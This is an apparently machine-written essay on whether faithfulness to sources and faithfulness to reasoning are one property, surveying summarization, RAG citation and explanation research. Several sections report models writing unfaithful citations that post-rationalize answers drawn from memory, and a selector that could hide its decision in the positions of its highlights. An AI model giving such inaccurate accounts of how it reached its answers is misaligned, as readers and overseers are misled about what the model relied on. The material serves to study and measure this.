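# Whether faithfulness to sources and faithfulness to reasoning are the same property

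## What the two uses of "faithfulness" mean

In research on language models, faithfulness is the degree to which a text is true to what it should represent. Source faithfulness, also called groundedness or factual consistency, is how well the source text in the model's input supports a summary or answer. Reasoning faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the computation that produced the model's output. A much-cited paper on each sense appeared at the 2020 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Since then, researchers have often written "faithfulness" without specifying which sense they mean.

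In summarization, a model writes a shorter version of a document while keeping its main content. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input for it to answer from. A given answer may come from those passages or from the model's parametric memory, which is the information it learned in training. Textual entailment is a stricter form of support, in which one text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2022) gives the example that "it rains heavily today" entails "it rains today", but not the reverse. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. It appears to explain how the model reached the answer, and reasoning faithfulness measures whether that explanation is accurate.

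### Support from a source

*Faithful to the Original* (2017) described a "faithfulness problem" in summarization. The definition that later surveys cite comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, by Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020). Under this definition, a summary is faithful if the source document supports every span of words in it, and hallucinated otherwise. Paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document count as supported.

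Maynez and colleagues give the example of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One summarization system wrote of "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", though the article mentions Khan without identifying him as a former mayor. They call this an intrinsic hallucination because it garbles material from the document. Another system put the election in 2016, as did the journalist who wrote the BBC's own summary. The year is correct, but it is an extrinsic hallucination because it appears nowhere in the article.

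The correct but unsupported year shows that source faithfulness differs from factuality, which is whether a statement is true of the world, whatever the source contains. Maynez and colleagues measured how often summaries are factual without being faithful. They took 500 BBC articles, each with four machine-written summaries and the journalist's one-sentence summary, and had three annotators mark the unsupported spans in every summary. The best system's summaries were faithful 26.9% of the time, and another 7.8% went beyond the article but were true. The journalists' summaries were faithful less often, with 76.9% containing something the article did not support. These sentences introduce the article more than they summarize it, and they draw on what the journalist already knew, so their unsupported content need not be false. Maynez and colleagues presumed them to be factual and left them out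 of the truth check.

Over 90% of the unsupported additions (extrinsic hallucinations) in the machine-written summaries were errors. A low faithfulness score was therefore a fair warning of falsehood in those systems, even though the definition of faithfulness does not involve truth. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept unsupported additions that were true and improved the summary.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that an answer can be wrong and still carry a correct citation if the cited document contains false information.

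*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) extends the definition beyond summarization to dialogue, question answering, translation and text written from data tables. It defines faithfulness as consistency with the provided source and treats it as the antonym of hallucination. It also adopts Maynez and colleagues' distinction between source knowledge and world knowledge, but notes that other authors had used the source itself as the standard of fact, which makes "factuality" and "faithfulness" mean the same thing. The source also varies by task. It may be an article, a table or the earlier turns of a conversation. In some work on question answering, it is world knowledge in general, which also removes the distinction.

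*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition for RAG. Under this definition, a faithful model answers when the passages contain enough evidence and declines when they do not, even if it knows the answer. Zhang and colleagues put the same questions to 39 models twice, once with a sufficient passage and once with the key information altered. Most of the models tended to answer when they should have declined. When a model gave the right answer despite the altered passage, Zhang and colleagues counted it as leakage from parametric memory, although a factuality score would reward the same response.

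### Reflecting the model's reasoning

The use of "faithful" for explanations is older. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a 1985 paper by Harrington and colleagues, and credit Ribeiro and colleagues with reinforcing it in 2016. Other researchers preferred "fidelity" or "descriptive accuracy" for roughly the same idea. Jacovi and Goldberg define an interpretation as faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. The interpretation may be a written explanation or something like a heat map that marks some input words as more important than others.

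Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an interpretation is to people. To illustrate the danger of confusing the two, they describe a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reasoned. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that played no part in the forecast. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that this may be the worst case, presumably because an unconvincing explanation does less harm. Lyu and colleagues cite studies, some on recidivism prediction, in which an unfaithful explanation could hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

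Lyu and colleagues also describe two extreme cases in which an explanation is either faithful or plausible, but not both. A complete copy of a model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation of the model, but it would convince nobody. In the other case, someone asks the intended audience which features they would use to make the decision themselves, then presents their reply as the model's explanation. The audience would find it perfectly plausible even though it had nothing to do with the model.

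This makes reasoning faithfulness hard to measure. Annotators can check a summary against an article because they have both in front of them. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out doing the same for explanations, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need it. In their view, human ratings of an explanation's quality measure only its plausibility. Researchers therefore use indirect tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. These tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can differ between tasks and models. For this reason, the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

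### The arguments of each function

It helps to write the two properties as functions and look at what each one needs as input:

- source faithfulness: *f*(output, source)
- reasoning faithfulness: *g*(model, input, output, explanation)

Computing *f* requires only two texts, the source and the output. Who or what wrote the output does not matter, so Maynez and colleagues could score journalists and machines on the same scale. Computing *g* requires a particular model, because *g* measures whether an explanation matches that model's computation.

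In an example from Mayne and colleagues, a model assesses two patients for heart disease. Their profiles differ only in age, and the model gives different answers, so age caused the difference. Suppose the model's explanation for one patient mentions only chest pain, which that patient's profile does record. The source fully supports what the explanation says about the patient, but the explanation omits the feature that changed the model's answer. If a second model wrote the same sentence about the same patient, and its answer did depend on chest pain, *f* would be the same and *g* would be higher.

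Formal definitions in recent papers have at least as many arguments as *g*. *RFEval* (2026) defines reasoning faithfulness for a reasoning trace, an optional explanation and an answer, all of which a specified model produces from a specified input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness for attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input mattered. Its definition is relative to a model, a family of interventions (deliberate changes whose effects the scores should predict) and a tolerance (how far off the predictions may be). On this definition, it makes no sense to call an attribution faithful without specifying all three.

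### One word for both

In ordinary English, "faithful" fits both uses. Wallat and colleagues quote the Cambridge Dictionary, which defines it as true to the details of an original, and that original can be a document or a computation. But a search for current papers on faithfulness will find both Zhang and colleagues, who score answers against passages, and Mayne and colleagues, who score explanations against behaviour. Both papers use the word in their titles without a qualifier.

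*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives both definitions and remarks that "many researchers confuse them". Its example is not a very good one, because the survey of hallucination it cites, which defines faithfulness by agreement with the user's input and by self-consistency, may have been using the source sense on purpose. The paper also describes work that counts reasoning as faithful when both the reasoning and the answer are correct. That is neither source faithfulness nor reasoning faithfulness, since a model can reach a wrong answer and report accurately how it did so.

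*Don't Believe Everything You Read* (Vakharia, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) is better evidence of confusion. Its introduction cites the definition of faithfulness for explanations (*g*), along with its contrast to plausibility, but the paper measures faithfulness to sources (*f*). Annotators gave each word in summaries of 600 conversations a "faithfulness" tag, for errors such as a wrong name or date. Those tags record whether a summary matches a conversation, not how the summarizing model reasoned.

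A metric's meaning can also change from one paper to the next. *LExT* (2025) introduced a score for explanations with a faithfulness component, which it says reflects the model's actual reasoning. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) adapts the same metric and describes it as a test of whether explanations are "firmly rooted in the underlying context". In one step of the adapted version, a model makes up questions from an explanation and then judges whether the explanation contains enough information to answer them. This step involves neither the source text nor the computation behind the original answer, so neither description seems to fit it.

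In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) find that "faithfulness" more commonly means logical consistency between the generated text and the question or earlier steps. The alternative meaning is accurate representation of the model's internal reasoning. But when they fit this alternative into their own scheme, they treat an answer as unfaithful if the preceding steps do not support it. This criterion only compares pieces of text, so it would not detect when a model computed its answer in some other way but wrote steps that support it.

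Some researchers have tried to avoid the ambiguity by using longer names. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, use "interpretability-faithfulness" for the reasoning sense and contrast it with whether an explanation reflects true knowledge of the world. Wallat and colleagues criticize earlier work on citations for applying the notions inconsistently, using "answer faithfulness" to mean only that the source supports the answer. They propose "citation faithfulness" for when the source supports the answer and the model also used it.

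Clearer names would not settle whether there are two properties. One position is that source faithfulness and reasoning faithfulness are different properties, and that a text can have either without the other. Another is that they are a single property or at least overlap, since a citation, for example, can be a claim about both a document and what the model used. A third, more sceptical position is that both kinds of score, as researchers compute them, measure only agreement between texts. Madsen and colleagues attribute part of this position to Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that existing work on the faithfulness of explanations has measured only consistency.

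## The case that they are two different properties

### Swapping the author

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a system that is given two documents and asked "What is the capital of Germany?" Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". Document 2 mentions only Berlin's night-life. The system answers that the capital is Berlin and cites document 1.

Suppose three different authors could have written this answer: a model that read the name in document 1, a model that remembered the name from training and then looked for a document that agreed, and a journalist who has lived in Berlin for years and added the citation out of habit. Document 1 supports the sentence equally well in all three cases, so *f*(output, source) is the same. Reasoning faithfulness differs, because the citation accurately describes where the first model got the answer but not where the second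 did. If the two were a single property, changing the author could not change one without changing the other.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of explanations assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If this is true, one could reply that replacing a model with another that behaves identically cannot change the reasoning, so the swap seems to fail. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether the assumption is valid. But the swap still works even if it is, because the two models only need to agree on one sentence. If document 1 named Bonn instead, the model that uses the document would answer Bonn, and the model that relies on memory would still answer Berlin. The test that Mayne and colleagues propose would detect this difference, because an observer who trusted the citation would expect the answer to change with the document and would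 be right about only one of the models.

The argument applies only to the source faithfulness of a text. The stricter definition from Zhang and colleagues scores a model's behaviour, so a change of model could change that score too.

### Cases of each combination

Two properties can be different and still always occur together. In a standard philosophical example, every animal with a heart also has kidneys, but having a heart is not the same as having kidneys. If source faithfulness and reasoning faithfulness were related in this way, a reader could use either score in place of the other. To rule this out, those who hold that the properties are separate need cases in which each occurs without the other.

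Most of them come from two recent experiments. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took questions that a model had answered from retrieved passages, replaced a value such as a year with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the questions again. They counted an answer as coming from the passages if it gave the false value, and from memory if it gave the original one. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave models documents that argued for a wrong answer to questions the models could already answer correctly.

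In the table below, each explanation is either a citation or a remark about where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues classify a citation that a model writes with its answer as a kind of self-explanation.

| | The source supports the output | The source does not support the output |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is true to the computation | A model copies the year 1967 for the first iPhone from an altered passage and cites that passage | A model rejects the treatment that a document recommends, gives a different one, and states that it has set the document aside |
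| The explanation is not true to the computation | A model remembers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that agrees | A model remembers that the Seljuk Empire began in 1037 and cites passages that give 1866 |

In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, gave both the iPhone and Seljuk answers. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, the model repeated that year and cited two of them. The passages supported the answer and were also the source of the year. When the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model gave the correct year, 1037, and cited two passages anyway. That citation misrepresented both what the passages contained and where the answer came from. Neither kind of faithfulness is the same as factuality, since the false iPhone answer does well on both and the true Seljuk answer fails both.

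The Berlin case worries researchers most because nothing in the answer looks wrong. Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalization, and it is common enough to matter. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on Wikipedia-based questions. Wallat and colleagues also describe a cruder version, in which the model cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears in it. That citation is the same kind of case as the Seljuk answer, since document 2 does not identify the capital.

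The opposite combination is also possible. One document that Luo and colleagues generated describes a man with a stab wound to the chest, whose symptoms call for pericardiocentesis (draining fluid from around the heart). The document confidently recommends thoracentesis, which drains the space around the lungs. Suppose a model recommends pericardiocentesis, and adds that the document advises something else and that it is relying on its own medical knowledge. Source faithfulness is low because the document does not support the answer, but the model's remark about where the answer came from is accurate.

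Models do give answers like this. Luo and colleagues tested five of them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions with misleading documents. About a third of the responses flagged the conflict, and every model was more likely to keep its own answer when it flagged the conflict. They scored only what the models wrote, so the results do not show that each justification matched the model's computation. But an answer that contradicts the document was not copied from it, and the models had already shown that they could answer these questions unaided, so such a remark is probably right about where the answer came from.

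Flagging a conflict does not guarantee this combination. Some responses, especially from the Gemini and Qwen models, pointed out the conflict and then adopted the document's answer anyway, so the document still supported the output. When Luo and colleagues moved from multiple-choice questions to realistic writing tasks, models flagged the conflict in nearly every response for the least plausible documents but in only about a quarter for the most plausible.

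Wallat and colleagues' definition of citation faithfulness requires both that the cited document support the statement and that the model have used the document. By stipulation, then, an unsupported answer can never have a faithful citation. They do describe a citation to a document that the model used but that does not contain the statement, as might happen if the model misread it. Such a citation is accurate about the answer's origin but fails their definition for lack of support. The definition would not need two separate conditions if a document's support guaranteed its influence.

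The table shows that neither property implies the other. It does not show how often each combination occurs, so the two properties could still be strongly correlated in practice.

### What a reader can check

Readers can compare an answer with a document to judge whether the document supports it, though they may disagree in hard cases. The two texts don't show how the model produced the answer. In the Berlin example, the model that used the document and the model that answered from memory wrote the same words with the same citation, so Wallat and colleagues conclude that an evaluation needs to examine the process as well as the output.

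In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) distinguish between whether a source could support a claim, which automatic checkers test by comparing the answer with its source, and whether the source caused the claim, which citation faithfulness depends on. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) draw much the same distinction between corroborative and contributive attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*.

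Van Dort and Heuss tested what causes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to cite a document. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them changed the model's tendency to begin a citation. The decision to cite relied heavily on whether the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model can cite in parallel with answering, in which case a citation would be poor evidence of how the model reached its answer. But they studied one small model with one document at a time and did not trace how it produced its answers, so the two processes may overlap more than these results suggest.

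In a study by Abbas and colleagues, three annotators each read 120 answers, along with the questions and passages, and judged whether each answer came from the passages or from the model's memory. The passages had been altered to contradict what the model learned in training, which gave the annotators a useful clue. Their judgements still matched the experiment's labels only 77% to 82% of the time, when guessing would have scored about 50%. In most of the disagreements, the annotators attributed an answer to memory although it repeated the passage's false value, often with an objection to it. Ordinary passages usually agree with what the model remembers, so readers would usually lack this clue.

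The problem remains when researchers design a model so that its explanation must be accurate in one respect. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discusses classifiers in which a selector highlights some words in a text and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor received nothing else. The highlights are also perfectly faithful to the source, since they are words taken from it. But the selector could make the decision itself and pass it on through the position of the highlights, for example by marking the beginning of a review for one verdict and the end for another. A person would then wrongly think that the meaning of the words had mattered.

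To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the positions of the highlights, without the words. For one system trained on film reviews, the classifier predicted the decision 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the design allows the predictor to use the positions, though it does not prove that the predictor did so. Comparing the highlights with the review would never reveal such use.

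Researchers can sometimes observe where a model's answer came from. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, created cases with a known origin. They first tested whether a model could recall a name from a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the text, so that the model had to use memory. If it could not, they left the name in, so that the model had to read it. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal states to tell the two kinds of case apart. The probes scored up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the passages scored about 0.66, so differences in wording explain some of this success but probably not most of it.

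These probes weaken the claim that the computation is hidden, at least for researchers with access to a model's internals. They do not help someone who sees only an answer and a citation. Brink and colleagues also obtained their training labels by ensuring that only one origin was available, whereas the Berlin case is difficult because both origins are available.

The difference in what people can check is a weaker argument for two properties than the author swap, because people can check a single property in different ways. For example, they can judge the same temperature by hand or with a thermometer. The difference matters more in practice, because someone can carefully check an answer against its source without learning how the answer was produced.

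### Whether support is evidence of use

Someone who thinks the two are a single property could accept all these cases and still argue that when a passage supports an answer, this is evidence that the model used the passage. Models that read their passages mostly write answers that the passages support. A reader who finds that an answer matches its source naturally infers that the model got it from there. If this inference were reliable, the distinction would have little practical importance.

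Bayes' rule gives the strength of the inference. Before checking the source, a reader has some odds that the model used it. Finding that the source supports the answer changes those odds as follows:

odds of use after the check = odds of use before × P(support if used) ÷ P(support if answered from memory)

The result depends on the final division. Suppose that an answer taken from a passage matches it 98% of the time and that the reader starts with even odds.

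| Answer | P(support if used) | P(support if answered from memory) | Ratio | Probability of use after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital of Germany | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 51% |
| The first iPhone came out in 1967 | 0.98 | 0.001 | 980 | 99.9% |

A model that ignored its documents would almost always answer "Berlin" anyway, so a match raises the reader's confidence that the model used them only from 50% to 51%. Almost no model would produce 1967 from memory, so a match there shows that it did. A true fact that the model could not have known, such as the outcome of a private meeting held after its training ended, works just as well. Researchers alter passages for the same reason, to create an answer that a model is very unlikely to produce from memory.

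Even odds may understate how often the model uses the passage. Abbas and colleagues checked which values Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages. When given passages, it answered from memory in 13.2% of the 220 cases where it could produce the value without them, and in 2.9% of the 205 cases where it could not. The 2.9% presumably includes facts that the model had memorized but did not produce when asked without passages. Taking the 13.2% as a rough guide, the reader of a well-known fact should start at about 86.8% confidence that the model used the passage. Finding support then raises this to 87.2%. The reader can be fairly confident, but almost entirely because of how this model tends to behave. The starting figure is uncertain because it comes from passages that contradicted the model's memory, and the share of answers from memory varied with how far the experimenters moved the dates.

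The same reasoning applies to explanations other than citations. In Mayne and colleagues' heart disease example, the explanation mentions chest pain, which the patient's profile records. The model could easily have written this whether or not chest pain affected its answer, so the explanation's agreement with the profile is very weak evidence about how the model reached that answer.

The objection therefore does not show that the two properties are the same. If they were, the probability that the source supports an answer from memory would be zero, but for Berlin it is close to one. To judge how much evidence a match provides, a reader also has to know what the model would have written without the source, which cannot be learned from the source or the answer.

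The objection has some force in practice. Many companies use retrieval to answer questions about internal records that no model saw in training. An answer that matches a specific detail in those records very probably came from them, so a source-faithfulness score is a reasonable proxy for whether the model used the records. The proxy is much worse for encyclopedic questions, because the model often saw the answer in training.

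## The case that they are one property or overlap

### One relation, two originals

The author swap result is compatible with faithfulness being a single property. On the single-property view, faithfulness is a relation *F*(text, original), much as "taller than" is a relation between two people. Anna can be taller than Ben and shorter than Carl without having two kinds of height. Similarly, source faithfulness is *F*(output, source) and reasoning faithfulness is *F*(explanation, computation). Replacing a model that read the answer with one that remembered it changes the computation but not the source, so only reasoning faithfulness should change.

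Treating faithfulness to sources and faithfulness to reasoning as one property fits the dictionary definition and ordinary usage of "faithful". A court transcript can be faithful to what people said, and a witness statement to what the witness saw, and a judge would object to the same faults in both. Models also make similar errors in summaries and explanations. A summary can garble the article or add something to it, and a model's explanation of its answer can misdescribe a factor that influenced the answer or add one that did not.

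The parallel is weaker for omissions. A one-sentence summary that leaves out most of an article can be faithful by Maynez and colleagues' definition, as long as the article supports every span of the summary. But in Mayne and colleagues' heart disease example, the explanation is unfaithful because it leaves out the patient's age. Someone who thinks the two are one property could reply that a text is unfaithful if it misleads people about the original, which a summary can also do by omission. That standard is reasonable, but researchers don't use it when they score summaries span by span.

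Even if *F* is a single relation, we cannot infer its value for one original from its value for another. If we know that Anna is taller than Ben, we still do not know whether she is taller than Carl. So the view could be right about what "faithful" means without justifying the use of one score in place of the other.

### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Worledge and colleagues make the unifying idea more precise. They noticed that two research communities used "attribution" for what they call "entirely separate techniques". In work on citations, researchers attribute an output to a source that backs it up, which is corroborative attribution. In work on training data, they attribute it to the examples that led the model to produce it, which is contributive attribution. Worledge and colleagues define both as cases of an attribution set:

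*A*(*Z*, *D*, *v*, *α*) = {(*z*, *s*) : *z* ∈ *Z*, *s* ∈ *D*, *v*(*z*, *s*) ≥ *α*}

Here *Z* is the set of pieces of output that need a source, and *D* is the collection of possible sources. The evaluator *v* scores how well a source *s* serves as an attribution for a piece *z*, and *α* is the lowest acceptable score. The set being defined contains every pair of *z* and *s* that scores at least *α*. In the running example, someone asks a model for the diameter of the moon and it answers "3,475 kilometers".

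The choice of evaluator determines the type of attribution. A corroborative evaluator compares the content of *z* with the content of *s* and returns 1 or 0. It might look for an exact match, a valid paraphrase or textual entailment. A contributive evaluator measures how important *s* was to a particular model *M*, by comparing the model with a version trained without *s*. The comparison can use the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the output, or the output itself:

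*v*<sub>cont</sub>(*z*, *s*) = 1 if *v*<sub>corr</sub>(*z*, *y′*) = 0, and 0 otherwise

In this formula, *y′* is the answer of the model trained without *s*. The evaluator checks whether *y′* still supports the original answer. If the model would have said "At least 3,000 kilometers" without a certain document, that document contributed to the original answer. If it would have said "3,475,000 meters", the document did not contribute, because that is the same length as in the original answer.

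Measurements of corroboration and contribution overlap because the contributive evaluator contains a corroborative one. Worledge and colleagues note that any corroborative evaluator can serve as that component. An entailment checker could therefore be part of both measurements, and its mistakes would affect both. But it would compare the answer with a source to measure corroboration, and with what the model would otherwise have said to measure contribution.

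The formal definition of contributive attribution covers only training data. In an appendix, Worledge and colleagues suggest extending it to text in the prompt by asking what the model would have answered without that text. With that extension, the framework applies to the question about Germany's capital. Under the entailment evaluator, the attribution set contains the answer "Berlin" paired with document 1, which names the capital. Under the contributive evaluator, the set is empty for a model that knows the answer, because removing either document doesn't change its answer. The definition, the answer and the documents are the same in both cases, and only the evaluator differs.

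The framework therefore gives the two types of attribution a common form without making them the same property. Worledge and colleagues point out, as the author swap does, that the corroborative set does not depend on the model, so another model with the same output would have the same set. They also describe tasks that need both types, which would not be necessary if one could replace the other. To show that a model has memorized a training text, for example, an auditor needs an output that matches the text exactly and evidence that the text strongly influenced that output. A lawyer who drafts a rental contract with a model may want to know which local laws support a clause and whether its wording came from another country's contracts.

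### The two claims in a citation

Citations are the clearest case of overlap. Wallat and colleagues call a citation of document *a* for statement *s* faithful if it meets three conditions:

- *a* is one of the documents that the system retrieved.
- *a* supports *s*.
- *a* causally affected *s*.

Support alone is citation correctness. The causal condition reflects the dictionary meaning of "attribute", which is to explain something by indicating its cause. Abbas and colleagues likewise treat a citation as both a claim about the document, that it supports the statement, and a claim about the model, that it took the statement from that document. A plain summary, by contrast, includes no claim about how the model wrote it.

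A faithful citation must therefore have both properties, but that does not make them the same property. A driving licence may require both a theory test and a road test, even though they measure different skills. Someone who learns only that a citation is unfaithful does not know whether the document lacks the statement, the model ignored the document, or both.

Later work keeps the parts separate. *Advancing ESG Intelligence* (2026), which presents a benchmark for sustainable finance, adopts Wallat and colleagues' definition and labels its conditions existence, support and causality. *ProvenAI* (2026) uses independent scores for whether the answer is correct, whether the cited titles match the expected ones, and whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

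A better argument for overlap than the conjunction itself comes from the ideal case that Wallat and colleagues describe, in which the model uses the document's information to generate the answer. In that case, the document has to affect the answer through the content that supports it. Suppose that document 1 names Berlin as the capital and also describes the Reichstag, the German parliament building. The sentence about the capital doesn't affect the model's answer, but the description of the Reichstag prompts the model to recall Berlin from training. The document supports the answer and helped to cause it, so the citation meets all three conditions, but it falls short of the ideal case because the supporting sentence had no effect.

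A good citation thus seems to involve a connection between support and cause, not just the presence of both. Wallat and colleagues suggest checking for this by altering the relevant information in the document and seeing whether the model gives a different statement or reaches the same one in a different way. In the Reichstag case, changing the sentence about the capital would change neither the statement nor how the model reached it. But even a definition that included this connection would have to treat support and cause as distinct in order to connect them.

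A test of faithfulness can also keep the causal condition and drop support. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) study whether models can name a piece of supplied information if, and only if, their answer depends on it. To measure dependence, the researchers remove the information and ask the question four more times. The information counts as influential if the original answer matched it and at most one of the four new answers does. If three or four still match, it counts as non-influential. Eleven frontier models answered questions that came with a user's suggestion, then had to state what they had relied on. Their balanced accuracy, which averages performance on influential and non-influential suggestions, was between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing scores 0.50.

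Zhou and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no model and attributes the answer to the suggestion whenever the two agree. The rule scored 0.76 to 0.89 overall, because models rarely gave a suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion had influenced them. When the suggestion was correct, the rule was near chance for the Qwen models. Agreement was therefore good evidence of the suggestion's influence mainly when the suggestion was wrong.

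### How ContextCite measures contribution

Retraining a model without each document would be far too expensive for everyday use, but removing a sentence from a prompt is cheap. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this to estimate which parts of the context led a model to write a given statement. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
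2. Make a shortened context by keeping or dropping each sentence at random, with equal probability. Calculate how likely the model would be to give its original response with this context, and repeat with other random selections.
3. Convert each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which suit a linear model better because they have no upper or lower limit.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. The fitting method, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero.
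5. Read each sentence's weight as its contribution.

Most responses depend on only a few sentences, so the method needs few repetitions. In one example, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Attributing a response still takes about 32 times as much compute as generating it.

A small example with invented numbers shows what the weights mean. A model reads three sentences from a patient's notes:

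- A: "Mrs Lee takes warfarin every evening."
- B: "Warfarin is a blood thinner."
- C: "Her next appointment is on Tuesday."

Someone asks whether Mrs Lee takes a blood thinner, and the model answers "Yes, warfarin". With three sentences there are only eight possible selections, so it is easy to try them all. Suppose that C never makes a difference:

| Sentences kept, with or without C | Probability of "Yes, warfarin" | Log-odds |
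|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 0.02 | −3.89 |
| B | 0.03 | −3.48 |
| A | 0.96 | 3.18 |
| A and B | 0.97 | 3.48 |

When every selection appears once, an ordinary linear fit gives each sentence a weight equal to the average log-odds with it minus the average without it. A's weight is 3.33 − (−3.68), or about 7.0. B's is 0.00 − (−0.36), or about 0.4, and C's is zero. Including A therefore multiplies the odds of the answer by about 1,100, and including B by only 1.4. The LASSO penalty would shrink both weights and could reduce B's to zero.

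Sentence B supports the answer, and someone who had never heard of warfarin would need it to check the answer against the notes. Sentence B gets almost no weight because the model already learned what warfarin is in training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such results may seem unintuitive, and explain that they follow from measuring contribution instead of corroboration. *Tokengeist* (2026), which applies ContextCite to conversations with AI agents, similarly interprets a high score as meaning that removing the source makes the text less likely, not that the model attended to the source.

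Whether B's low weight is a mistake is disputed. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) argue that a passage that helps a model answer correctly should keep its score even if the model learned the same thing in training. When they fine-tuned models on cybersecurity texts, the attribution scores from ContextCite and two similar methods fell. They call this unfaithful attribution and warn that a system might discard evidence people need to verify the response.

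That worry is about support. A weight close to zero is correct as a measure of whether the answer depended on B, but misleading as a guide to which sentences to show a doctor who wants to check the answer. Trinh and colleagues seem to want one score to serve both purposes, and the warfarin example suggests that no single score can. Their other criticism is harder to answer. They point out that one cannot tell from a low score whether a passage is irrelevant, like C, or merely familiar, like B. They gave fine-tuned models a mixture of passages from texts the models had trained on and texts they had not, and tried to tell the two apart using the scores from four methods. The best result was 0.52, where guessing would give 0.50.

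The method can also mismeasure contribution. If the notes stated twice that Mrs Lee takes warfarin, each statement would get a weight of about 3.5, although removing either one alone would change nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that a linear model may fit poorly when sources repeat each other. In another of their examples, a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The context gives the year of birth, but ContextCite may find no source for the age, because the model can derive it from the sentence it has just written.

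Abbas and colleagues tested whether ContextCite could distinguish answers that Qwen2.5-7B took from its passages from answers that it remembered. ContextCite scored 0.507, no better than guessing. Their explanation is that removing a passage makes every candidate answer less certain at once, without forcing the model to choose between the passage's answer and its own. The size of the drop then shows how much the passage raised the answer's probability, which does not necessarily show where the answer came from. Other methods that work by removing passages share this limitation, including those that estimate the effect of leaving out each passage in turn. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few calls to the model such an estimate needs, but using fewer calls would not change what the estimate measures.

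Checking both contribution and support can be more useful than checking either alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasoned that a statement is less likely to be accurate if the sentences that led to it do not support it. They used ContextCite to rank the sentences that contributed most to an answer from Llama-3-8B, then gave the model the top-ranked sentences and asked whether the answer was correct. The model was better at recognizing its correct answers this way than when it reread the entire context. Having the model judge whether those sentences supported the answer would have added nothing if contribution and support were the same property.

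### When the passage contradicts memory

The two properties come closest to being the same in research on knowledge conflicts, where the retrieved text contradicts what a model learned in training. Researchers there call a model "context-faithful" if it follows the text. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) lists two failures of contextual faithfulness, which are contradicting the context and not making full use of it. The first concerns whether the context supports the response, and the second concerns whether the model uses the context, but the same experiment covers both. When important names in the context are replaced with other names of the same type, Qwen3-8B's accuracy falls from 71% to 56%.

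In *Faithfulness-QA*, Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026) built a dataset of 99,094 such conflicts for training and testing models. Their program takes a question and a passage from an existing dataset and finds the name or date in the passage that answers the question. It replaces that answer throughout the passage with another of the same type, drawn from a list of 76,953 names and dates, and records the replacement as the new correct answer. For example, one question asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared at Lourdes in 1858. The original passage names Saint Bernadette Soubirous, and the altered one names Kiyomori.

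A model that answers "Kiyomori" almost certainly got the name from the passage, which supports that answer. If the model answers "Bernadette" instead, it relied on memory, and the passage no longer supports the answer. On questions like this, scores for whether the passage supports the answer would be nearly identical to scores for whether the model used the passage. This is the best evidence that the two properties overlap, and it explains why people who work with these datasets have little reason to distinguish them.

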